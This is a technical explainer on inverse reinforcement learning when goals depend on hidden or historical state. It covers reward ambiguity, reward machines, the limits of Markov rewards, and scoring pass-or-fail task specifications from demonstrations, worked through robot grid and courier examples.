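# Learning goals from demonstrations when the task has hidden state: inverse reinforcement learning, memory and specifications

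## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what can be hidden from it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. The input is a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions. The output is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state and action, chosen so that the expert's behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the reward.

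Writing the reward function is often the hard part. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that even inserting a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward function if the robot works from camera pixels. They add that people can demonstrate tasks such as walking or driving far more easily than they can specify a reward for them. Google Maps has used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, believe this is the largest published application.

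Inferring an expert's reward, rather than copying the expert's actions, can help a learner in situations the expert never demonstrated. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot crossing a city. Copied turns are useless at a junction the expert never visited, but a preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies there. This works only if the inferred reward captures what the expert was after. Most of the standard theory assumes that the reward depends only on the present state and that the learner sees all of that state, but quite ordinary tasks break both assumptions.

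### The decision process and its inverse

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule giving the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state.

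A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory, whose discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The quantity Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, so an optimal policy picks the action with the largest Q in each state.

IRL replaces R in this list with demonstrations, but many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Gammelli and colleagues note that such a reward conveys no preference. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

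Potential shaping is less obvious and causes more trouble. Give each state an arbitrary number h(s), its potential, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where E[h(s′)] is the average potential of the next state. The agent now receives the discounted potential of each state it enters and pays the potential of each state it leaves. Along a trajectory every payment cancels the receipt before it, and only −h(s₀) survives, the potential of the starting state, which no action can alter. (In tasks that end, the potential of the final states must be zero.) All policies shift by the same amount and their ranking stays put.

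We can count how much freedom this leaves in the reward. On a grid of 25 tiles with four moves, a reward for every tile and move has 100 numbers, while a policy that randomises among the moves has 75, three free probabilities per tile. The policy therefore leaves 25 numbers undetermined, one potential per tile. Rawat and Rust give the general form of this count. They also point out that the learner can always set the reward to log π(a|s), the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, which fits perfectly under the usual noisy-expert model. This is the true reward after shaping, but it only restates the expert's behaviour and so doesn't reveal the goal.

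The ambiguity doesn't matter for reproducing the expert in the same environment, but it does when the environment changes. A learner that stores R′ as one number per state and action has averaged the potentials over the old transition probabilities. Under new probabilities the potentials no longer cancel, and two rewards that were indistinguishable now lead to different behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to an additive constant. Gleave and Toyer add that rewards can also differ in states the expert never entered, about which the demonstrations give no information.

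### Two models of an imperfect expert

Real experts waste steps, and if the learner assumed the expert was perfectly optimal, one wasted step could rule out every reward except trivial ones. IRL therefore needs a model of how the expert errs. Two such models recur throughout the literature on hidden state.

The first is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses actions with probability

P(a|s) ∝ exp(αQ(s, a)).

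The factor α sets how reliable the expert is. Suppose the robot stands beside a charger worth 1, with γ = 0.9. Moving onto the charger has Q = 1; bumping into a wall and charging one step later has Q = 0.9. With α = 1, the expert picks the better move about 52 per cent of the time. With α = 50, it does so more than 99 per cent of the time. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses α = 50 in its experiments.

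Multiplying these probabilities over all the recorded steps gives the likelihood P(D|R) of the demonstrations D under a candidate reward R. The transition probabilities enter the product too, but they are the same for every candidate and drop out. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over rewards:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R)·P(R),

where the prior P(R) expresses which rewards the learner finds plausible beforehand. The output is a distribution over goals, which is an honest way to report an ambiguous problem. It is also expensive to compute: Gleave and Toyer, writing in 2022, knew of demonstrations only in fairly simple environments such as small, discrete MDPs.

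The noise model removes some of the ambiguity. Under a zero reward, the expert would act uniformly at random, so any purposeful demonstration is evidence against it. Rescaling the reward now changes the predicted behaviour, but it has the same effect as changing α, so the learner must fix α to distinguish a strong preference from a careful expert. Potential shaping remains undetectable because it lowers Q(s, a) by h(s) for every action, and the common factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

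The second model, maximum causal entropy, starts from the statistics of the behaviour. The analyst chooses features φ(s, a), for instance an indicator for each colour of tile, and assumes a reward θ·φ(s, a) with unknown weights θ. The return of any policy then depends only on its expected discounted feature counts: how often, in discounted terms, it touches each colour. An imitator whose counts equal the expert's earns exactly what the expert earns, whatever the true weights are. Many policies can match the counts, however, and among them the method takes the one with the largest causal entropy,

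H(π) = E[−Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)],

that is, the most random policy that still reproduces the statistics. The reasoning is that any further regularity would be the analyst's invention. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which takes the method to very large populations of interacting agents, justifies the choice in the same terms, as the least biased account of the data.

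"Causal" means that each action's probability depends only on what came before it. The older version of the method maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer show that this biases it towards actions with uncertain outcomes, such as stepping on a slippery tile. The two versions agree in deterministic environments.

Solving the constrained problem yields the reward as a by-product. Each feature-matching constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, a number that measures how hard the constraint pulls on the solution, and these multipliers are the weights θ. The resulting policy again has an exponential form,

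π(a|s) = exp(Q̃(s, a) − Ṽ(s)), with Ṽ(s) = log Σₐ exp Q̃(s, a),

where Q̃(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted expectation of Ṽ at the next state. In practice the algorithm guesses θ, computes this policy, works out its feature counts, and moves θ in the direction of the expert's counts minus the policy's. If the expert steps on brown tiles more often than the current policy does, the weight on brown goes up.

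The two formulas differ in how the expert expects to act later. A Boltzmann-rational expert plans as though it will act perfectly from the next step on, but it can still err at every step. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, the expert's values already allow for its own later randomness, and the tilde marks this "soft" version of Q. Rawat and Rust regard the soft version as the internally consistent one. They are right about the algebra, but which version better describes a human demonstrator is an empirical question. Under either model, shaping cannot be detected from the expert's behaviour.

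Neither model strictly requires a Markov reward. Gleave and Toyer note that the original derivation of maximum causal entropy covered features of whole trajectories, and that the familiar algorithm is derived from the special case where features decompose step by step. The Markov assumption was introduced because it reduces the computation needed.

### A goal that needs memory

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example, reused in later work, of what that assumption excludes. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid of coloured tiles. It must reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, without touching a red one, which is lava. If it has stepped on a blue tile, which is water, it must dry off on a brown tile before it goes to a yellow one.

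When the robot is on a plain tile next to the yellow charger, it should step onto the charger if it came by a dry route. If it waded through water, it should turn round and look for a brown tile. The position is the same in both cases but the right action differs, so no policy based only on position can be right in both. A reward based only on position fails too, because it would have to be given for reaching the charger in one case and withheld in the other. The reward is therefore history-dependent, or "non-Markovian". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of history, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has recharged while wet.

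Position still qualifies as a state by the engineer's definition. Gammelli and colleagues define the state of a system as a minimal set of variables that, together with the control inputs, determines its future evolution, whatever happened before. In this grid a wet robot moves exactly as a dry one does, so position is enough to predict motion, but not to determine whether the robot has done its job. A designer could fit a moisture sensor and add its reading to the state, which would then include the information held in the first bit of memory. But the designer would already have to know that wetness matters, which is the sort of thing IRL is supposed to find out.

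Stating the rule precisely requires labels. A label is a named event or property that is true in a state, and a labelling function assigns labels to states. Here the labels are the four colours, and plain tiles have none. A specification is a rule that each whole trajectory either satisfies or violates. Formally, it is the set of acceptable trajectories, and it can serve as a reward of 1 for trajectories in the set and 0 for the rest.

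Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for writing such rules, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". The charger task is a conjunction of three LTL formulas: eventually yellow; always not red; and always, if blue, then not yellow until brown. "Until" has its weak sense here, so a robot that reaches neither yellow nor brown also satisfies the third formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write that formula in terms of the past: whenever the robot is on yellow and has at some point been on blue, it has not touched blue since it last touched brown. Demonstrations can also be used to infer a specification of this kind, but the formula alone does not specify what a robot should remember while it is moving.

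An automaton consists of a finite number of memory states, called nodes, and a rule for moving between them as labels arrive. The charger task, if it ends at the first yellow or red tile, needs four nodes: Dry, Wet, Passed and Failed. The automaton starts in Dry. A blue tile moves it from Dry to Wet, and a brown tile moves it back. A yellow tile moves it from Dry to Passed, or from Wet to Failed. A red tile moves it from either Dry or Wet to Failed. Any other tile leaves the node unchanged, and nothing leads out of Passed or Failed. A robot that crosses blue, plain, brown and yellow tiles therefore goes through Wet, Wet, Dry and Passed, but without the brown tile it would end in Failed.

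A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by its nodes, a starting node, a transition rule that reads labels, and an output rule. In the simple version, the output is a number attached to each transition. For the charger, the transition from Dry on yellow gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. Because the reward is given on the transition, the end nodes don't have to distinguish success from failure, and Passed and Failed can merge into one. That leaves three nodes, the same number that Topper and colleagues use for their version of the task. Unlike a specification, a reward machine can give different amounts of reward for different achievements.

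A reward machine with one node is an ordinary Markov reward. Because any reward machine has finite memory, it can only sort histories into finitely many classes, each of which a finite automaton can recognise. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that no reward machine can express a reward that depends on an open-ended count, such as how many times the agent has reached a certain state.

The last construction, the product MDP, lets the standard theory handle memory. Its states are all pairs of an environment state and a node, such as (tile, Dry) and (tile, Wet). When the robot moves, the tile changes with its usual probability, and the label of the new tile determines the new node. The reward depends only on the current pair and the new tile's label, so it is Markov in the product. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected return in the product as it does in the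 original environment with the machine running alongside. Both expert models still apply, with Q(s, u, a) in place of Q(s, a), where u is the node.

The product is also small, with 75 states for 25 tiles and three nodes. A learner that stored the robot's entire history instead would face more than a million possible sequences of moves after ten steps. But building the product requires the reward machine, which is the goal the learner is trying to infer. Topper and colleagues note that the expert optimises in the product, while the learner has only the bare MDP and the demonstrations.

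### Three kinds of hidden state

The charger task, as told so far, hides one kind of thing. Demonstrations can leave out two others, and they call for different remedies.

Hidden task state is the progress that the goal depends on, which here is the node, Dry or Wet. The expert knows the node, and only the learner does not. The learner may well have seen every tile that the robot crossed, and given the reward machine, it could replay the labels and work out the node at each step. Better sensors would not help, because the learner doesn't know that blue and brown are worth remembering and that, say, the number of left turns is not.

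Hidden environment state is a fact about the world. For example, suppose the nearer of two chargers has lost power. If it has an indicator light that the expert can see, but the recording contains only positions, then only the learner doesn't know the charger is dead. It sees the expert walk past a charger that seems to work and go to a distant one for no apparent reason. If there is no light, the expert doesn't know either and has to act on a guess.

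The second situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent sees only through incomplete or noisy observations. For example, a robot's satellite receiver may report its position but not its heading. An agent in a POMDP acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it cannot see, and revises it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the expert thinks it 70 per cent likely that the nearer charger works, and knows that a working charger hums audibly 80 per cent of the time while a dead one seems to hum 10 per cent of the time. If it comes closer and hears nothing, the probability that the charger works falls to 0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 34 per cent, and the expert turns back. A log of positions would record the U-turn but not the reason for it. Like the node of a reward machine, the belief summarises the past, but it summarises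 evidence about the world rather than progress towards the goal.

Economists have long modelled agents that see something the observer doesn't. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent sees the recorded state s and a private shock ε for each action, and always takes the best action given both. To an observer who sees only s, its choices look random. If the shocks follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities given s have exactly the soft exponential form of maximum causal entropy. So the same formula can describe an expert who randomises or one who never errs but sees more than the learner does.

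The formula does not handle the hidden state in the charger task, because its derivation assumes that, given the recorded state, today's shocks carry no information about tomorrow's. Wetness lasts until the robot reaches a brown tile, and a dead charger stays dead. Such persistent information produces connected runs of odd-looking behaviour, which a noise model that draws independently at each step can generate only by coincidence.

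Finally, hidden demonstrator state is the expert's current intention or beliefs. The expert may decide halfway to the charger to inspect something in a corner before charging, and a learner that assumes one fixed goal must make sense of the detour. Or the expert may wrongly believe that the nearer charger is dead. Only the learner lacks the information here, in the sense that the expert acts on its own intention and beliefs, although it does not know when a belief is false.

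False beliefs are a particular problem for IRL because a belief and a preference can explain the same action. The expert who avoids the nearer charger may think it is broken or may dislike that corner of the grid. Rawat and Rust treat this as a broader form of reward ambiguity, in which behaviour alone does not jointly determine the reward, the discount factor and the agent's expectations about the world. The usual solution is to assume that the agent's expectations are correct. The alternative is to know the reward already. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, which could estimate what servers believed about the effect of each serve direction because it assumed that they wanted to win the game and restricted the form of their beliefs. An IRL learner can seldom assume the goal, since the goal is what it is trying to infer.

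## What goes wrong when the goal depends on history and the learner assumes it does not?

A courier robot takes parcels from a warehouse to two depots, turning left at a junction for depot A and right for depot B. Deliveries must alternate between the depots, starting with A. In six demonstrated trips, the expert turns left, right, left, right, left and right. A learner that records only the robot's position has one state for the junction, and in that state the expert turns left three times and right three times.

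Under the Boltzmann model, the odds of left against right are exp(α(Q(junction, left) − Q(junction, right))). The observed odds are even, so the learner infers that the two Q-values are equal and that the expert doesn't care which depot gets the parcel. More demonstrations only strengthen this inference, because the odds are still even after six thousand trips.

A robot that copies those odds turns left or right at random, with equal probability. It serves the depots in the required order over six trips with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1/64. Favouring one direction is no better, because if the robot turns left with probability p on every trip, two consecutive parcels go to different depots with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most a half. If the robot instead maximises the inferred reward, the two turns are tied, and software that always breaks ties the same way will send every parcel to one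 depot.

Adding one bit of memory that records which depot had the last parcel fixes this. The bit starts at B, and the junction becomes two states, one for each value of the bit. The expert always turns right when the bit is A and left when it is B, so the learner no longer needs noise to explain the expert's turns.

The demonstrations contain evidence for the bit. The six observed turns have a probability of 1/64 if the expert chooses each one by flipping a coin, but they are nearly certain if a reliable expert uses the bit. After twenty trips, the ratio of these probabilities is about a million to one. But a learner can use this evidence only if one of its candidate models includes the bit, and even then the turns don't show whether alternating is part of the goal or just the expert's habit.

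The same averaging happens when a learner can observe the rewards. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, describe a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet been served, while its state records only current requests and deliveries. Suppose an earlier request is still open on 30 per cent of the occasions when the robot could make coffee, and serving it earns a reward of 1, so making coffee earns 0.3 on average. If making coffee carries a penalty of 0.2, the robot always makes it, and if the penalty is 0.4, it never does, whether or not an earlier request is open.

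### What no Markov reward can express

The learner at the junction could not have chosen a Markov reward that makes the expert's alternation strictly better than every other policy. In a finite MDP with a Markov reward and discounting, some policy that takes a fixed action in each state is always optimal. At the junction, that means always A or always B, so one of these two policies earns at least as much as alternating, whatever rewards the learner assigns to positions and turns.

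Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study this limit in general for three forms of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. For each form, they prove that there are tasks and environments for which no Markov reward captures the task. In one example, a robot on a grid may move in any direction but must always keep to the same one. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no reward based on grid position makes those four better than all the others.

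Their smallest interesting counterexample has two states and two actions, and the robot must choose a different action in each state. To see why this fails, suppose that the states are two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and that pressing either button moves the robot to the other room. Let x(i) be the reward for button i in the first room and y(j) the reward for button j in the second. A policy that always presses i in the first room and j in the second earns

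(x(i) + γy(j)) / (1 − γ²).

The returns of the two acceptable policies, red–green and green–red, add up to a total that contains each of the four button rewards once. The returns of the two unacceptable policies, red–red and green–green, add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. A Markov reward has to assign a reward to the second button without reference to the first, but the task depends on whether the two buttons differ.

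Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that, for a known task and environment, either finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact shares mean little because random sets of policies are not a sample of what people want from robots, but tasks with no suitable Markov reward are clearly not limited to contrived cases.

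Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any single policy with a fixed action in each state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. An IRL learner watching an expert who follows such a policy can therefore always find a Markov reward that fits, even if no Markov reward expresses the expert's actual goal. Skalse and Abate still prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum and the reward must therefore rank imperfect policies correctly too. This standard is sensible for a reward that will train a robot, but it is stricter than necessary for a learner that only has to predict the expert in a familiar environment.

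Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify the exact condition that the junction violates. The reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories and over lotteries between histories. They take four axioms from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

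- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, never reverses their order.
- Continuity: for any three ranked options, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

Under these four axioms each history h has a utility u(h), and the better lottery is the one with the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about time. Putting the same step t in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but may not reverse it:

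u(t·h) − u(t·h′) = γ(t)·(u(h) − u(h′)), with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, represents the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

A task that alternates deliveries between A and B violates the fifth axiom. After a delivery to A, delivering to B is better than delivering to A again, so the axiom requires u(B) > u(A). After a delivery to B, delivering to A is better, so the axiom also requires u(A) > u(B).

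### What extra memory repairs

The usual reply is that the state was too small. If the designer adds whatever the goal depends on, the reward becomes Markov, and Gaon and Brafman consider this possible "except for pathological cases". Bowling and colleagues show how to do it whenever the first four axioms hold. They define the reward for a step t after a history h as the utility that the step adds,

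r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

These increments add up along a trajectory to the utility of the whole history. If the state contains the entire history, such a reward depends only on the state and the new step, so it is Markov. The courier and the buttons each need only one bit of memory, not the entire history.

Risk is a harder case. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. Suppose the objective is the average total minus λ times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. This second policy is better for any λ above 2, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it. Adding the first reward to the state allows a Markov reward function to make this policy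 optimal. That function still doesn't reproduce the objective's full ranking of policies, because variance depends on how totals differ across runs and can't be expressed as a sum of rewards given within each run.

Economists more often model caution with a concave function f of the return, so that a guaranteed 5 can be worth more than an even chance of 11 or nothing. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward on the original states achieves this when γ is at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, the return under one is a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant, so a designer can rescale or shift the return but cannot apply a curved function to it. If the running total were added to the state, the reward at each step could be the change in f, but that total may take an enormous number of values, whereas the courier's memory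 took two.

Skalse and Abate mention an exception. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a Markov reward can express any transformation of the return, because each state already encodes the history that led to it. They set the exception aside because building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

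A single reward function cannot express some goals, however much the robot remembers. Skalse and Abate prove that, for tasks with several reward functions and a rule for combining them, a single Markov reward can replace the whole set only if the rule ranks policies by a weighted sum. This excludes strict priorities, maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another, and raising the lowest-scoring reward as far as possible. They explain the result by noting that the right choice may depend on what the agent has already collected, which seems to suggest that memory would help.

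But the problem appears even when there is no history to remember. Suppose the courier has one parcel, and the rule is to maximize the lower of the two depots' expected deliveries. Choosing the depot by a fair coin flip gives each an average of half a parcel, while definitely sending the parcel to A or to B leaves the other with nothing, so the rule ranks the coin flip above both fixed choices. Under any reward, however, the coin flip's expected reward is the average of the rewards for the two fixed choices, so it cannot exceed both. The rule therefore violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues find violations of independence and continuity in tasks that constrain expected rewards, and their history-based reward requires both axioms.

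Skalse and Abate's last class is modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could do, such as the instruction to always be able to return to the start. In one known building, a designer can list the rooms with no way back and attach an ordinary penalty to each. No single reward works in every building, unless the modal condition makes no practical difference. A better record of the robot's past doesn't help, because a new floor plan changes which rooms have no way back. Linear temporal logic wouldn't help either, because its formulas describe only what actually happens on a trajectory.

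Many reward-learning methods fit a single Markov reward to whatever data they receive. Skalse and Abate conclude that these methods assume the wrong model in many situations. Their theorems don't show how much worse a robot would do in those situations with the best Markov approximation to the task.

### A reward that fails on a new map

A learned reward can fail on a new map even when the task needs no memory. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report an example from a version of the charger task without water or drying tiles, where the robot only had to reach a charger and avoid lava. They applied maximum entropy IRL, an older method related to the causal one, to the demonstrations. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising the learned reward avoided the lava on the original grid and reached a charger. They then removed the top-left charger and kept the same reward and discount factor.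 The best path under that reward now led into the lava, although there was a safe route to another charger.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on a charger and a penalty of 1 for entering a lava tile, and γ stays at 0.69. If a charger is four safe steps away, the robot has no reason to touch lava. Now suppose that charger is removed, and the next one is ten steps away by a safe route or four by a route that enters lava at the second step. The safe route is worth 0.69¹⁰/0.31, or about 0.08. The lava route is worth 0.69⁴/0.31 − 0.69², or about 0.26, so the robot takes it. Demonstrations on the original grid may give little reason to infer a heavier penalty, because even a light penalty keeps an optimal robot off the lava there.

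In this calculation, a lava penalty of 3 would have been enough on any grid with a safe way to move. After touching lava, the robot can earn at most 0.69/0.31 at a charger, or about 2.2 as valued at the moment of contact, so stepping on lava is never worthwhile. So there is a Markov reward that works on both maps, and the robot needs no memory to follow it. The lava result is a failure of transfer, because the demonstrations determined the behaviour on one grid but left open the trade-off between danger and delay that mattered on the next.

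Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a different discount factor could keep the agent out of the lava, but object that someone would have to find it by hand. They use the example to argue for pass-or-fail specifications, in which no amount of charging makes up for touching lava. That is an advantage, but the example shows only that this one learned reward was brittle.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments with the same states and actions, even when no single reward suits them all. A learner could then succeed in each environment separately and still have no reward that works in all of them. This can also happen without hidden memory, so poor transfer alone is weak evidence that a goal depends on history.

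### Which memory should the learner add?

Enlarging the state does work for the courier and for the robot that must not charge while wet, but the learner isn't told what to add.

The learner can avoid deciding what to remember by storing the full history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With four labels, like the four moves on the grid, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, histories of ten steps and about a trillion of twenty. Ten demonstrations of ten steps each cover at most about a hundred histories, including partial ones. The learner has no record of what the expert would do after nearly all the others, and it cannot generalize from similar histories without some idea of which differences matter. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to doubt that rewards on full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

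A common compromise is to keep a window of recent observations. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) cite the practices of stacking successive Atari frames into one state and feeding past states to a recurrent network, but object that the resulting models are sparse and make the rewards hard to interpret. A fixed-length window can also be too short. If the trip from a depot back to the junction takes twelve steps, a window of ten won't contain the last delivery, and lengthening it to twelve multiplies its possible contents by sixteen.

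A designer could instead add one bit for every event that might matter. Each bit doubles the number of states, so ten bits turn one junction into 1,024 states, and a hundred demonstrated visits would cover fewer than a tenth of them. A learner that treats these states as unrelated may have less evidence about the one bit that matters than it had before.

The product MDP avoids this blow-up when someone supplies the automaton. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives an algorithm that converts a history-dependent reward, written in a suitable formal notation, into an equivalent MDP with a Markov reward. Without a stated reward, the learner must search for the automaton, and the number of candidates grows quickly. With four labels, an automaton with two nodes has 2⁸ = 256 possible transition rules. Three nodes allow 3¹² = 531,441, and four nodes, the size of the pass-or-fail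 automaton for the charger task, allow 4¹⁶, or more than four billion. Many of these differ only in the names of their nodes, but many distinct candidates remain.

Hyde and Santos use observed rewards to work out what memory a task needs. They look for "reward conflicts", in which the same state, action and next state are followed by different rewards on different occasions. If rewards are deterministic, each conflict proves that the state leaves out information that affects the reward. Their method searches for the smallest memory that removes every conflict, starting with two nodes and adding another only when no solution exists with the current number.

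Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, let the learner experiment as well. It tries chosen sequences of observations to find out what reward they earn, returns to the start between attempts, and tests each automaton it proposes against further experience. In one of their test problems, a robot must find a map, then obtain equipment or a guide, then find a treasure and sell it. The robot can find out whether the equipment matters by repeating the task without it.

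An IRL learner with only recorded demonstrations has neither source of information. The recordings contain no rewards, so they contain no reward conflicts. At the junction, the demonstrator takes two different actions in what the learner sees as one state, and the learner models the difference as ordinary randomness. It cannot send two parcels in a row to depot A to check whether the second still earns a reward.

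The learner also faces a computational obstacle. Gaon and Brafman recall that learning an exact automaton from an arbitrary set of labelled examples is hard, and that under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient method can guarantee even an approximately correct one. Guaranteeing efficiency requires extra help, such as a teacher who answers the learner's questions. These are worst-case results, and some practical algorithms work without such guarantees. But in that setting the examples are labelled right or wrong, whereas an expert's demonstrations are mostly examples of success.

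Even an exhaustive search over small memories can find more than one that fits the demonstrations. A bit that records the last depot would explain the courier's alternation between depots A and B, but so would a bit that records whether the trip number is odd or even. Suppose depot A is closed on the third trip and the parcel goes to B instead. On the fourth trip, a robot that remembers the last depot goes to A, while one that tracks odd and even trips goes to B for the third time in a row. If the depots were never closed during the demonstrations, the learner cannot use the recordings to choose between the two bits.

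## How can a pass-or-fail task specification be inferred from demonstrations?

A learner that considers only pass-or-fail goals has an easier search than one that must also decide what each step is worth. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who devised the charger task, score each candidate rule based on how often the demonstrations satisfy it and how often a robot moving at random would.

### From two success rates to a score

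The derivation starts with a robot that picks every action uniformly at random. The transition probabilities, which the learner must know, determine the probability P₀(ξ) that this robot produces a trajectory ξ. Let q be the probability that the robot satisfies the rule φ, and p the probability that the demonstrator does. The value φ(ξ) is 1 if the trajectory ξ passes and 0 if it fails.

Many distributions over trajectories would give the demonstrator a success rate of p. As in maximum entropy IRL, the learner takes the least committed one, which has the form

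P(ξ|φ) = P₀(ξ)·exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z,

where λ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours success and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since φ(ξ) is either 0 or 1, the exponential takes only two values. All passing trajectories therefore gain probability by one common factor, and all failing ones lose it by another. The passing trajectories had a total probability of q under random actions and must now have p, so their factor is p/q. For failing trajectories the factor is (1 − p)/(1 − q), and the learner never needs to compute λ or Z.

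Now take n independent demonstrations, of which k pass. The terms P₀(ξ) are the same for every candidate rule and cancel in any comparison, which leaves a log-likelihood of

k·ln(p/q) + (n − k)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The learner doesn't know p, but it can use k/n as an estimate. With k = pn, the expression becomes

n·[p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The quantity in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability p and the other with probability q. It measures how much evidence a toss of the first coin gives, on average, that the coin is not the second one. The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2.

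The formula gives a rule and its opposite the same score, because swapping passes and failures leaves the divergence unchanged. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as random actions, and rule out any candidate with p below q.

Suppose a learner has ten demonstrations on the charger grid and compares three rules, with these invented success rates:

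| Rule | Demonstrator's rate | Random rate | Nats per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid lava | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Full charger task | 0.9 | 0.02 | 3.20 |
| Full charger task within eight steps | 0.6 | 0.005 | 2.51 |

With equal priors, the full task is exp(10 × 0.69), or about 1,000, times as probable as its eight-step version given the demonstrations. It is about 75 billion times as probable as "avoid lava", even though one demonstration fails the full task and none touches lava.

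Half of all random runs also avoid lava, so a demonstration that does so is only weak evidence for the lava rule. Under the full-task rule, each demonstration that passes multiplies the likelihood by 0.9/0.02, or 45, while the one that fails divides it by about 10. Under the eight-step rule, each pass multiplies the likelihood by 120, but four of the ten demonstrations fail. The score therefore favours rules that the demonstrator usually obeys and random runs rarely obey.

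At its extreme, this preference leads to memorisation. All ten demonstrations satisfy the rule "follow exactly one of these ten recorded paths". If the moves are deterministic and each path has ten steps, a random robot satisfies it with probability 10/4¹⁰, or about one in 100,000. The rule therefore scores 11.6 nats per demonstration, far more than any rule in the table, but it is useless on a new map. The likelihood does not prevent this, so the learner needs either a prior that penalises such rules or a list of candidates that excludes them.

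### Searching an ordered set of rules

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues search a list of candidate rules. Checking whether the demonstrations satisfy a rule takes little computation, but computing the random success rate q can take a great deal, because it requires counting all the trajectories that pass. They designed the search to compute q as seldom as possible.

The learner uses the fact that some rules imply others. Every trajectory that completes the charger task within eight steps also completes the charger task, and every trajectory that completes the task avoids lava. When one rule implies another, a random robot is no more likely to satisfy the stricter one, so the stricter rule has an equal or lower q. If both rules fit the same number of demonstrations, the stricter one scores at least as high, and the learner can skip the looser one without computing its q.

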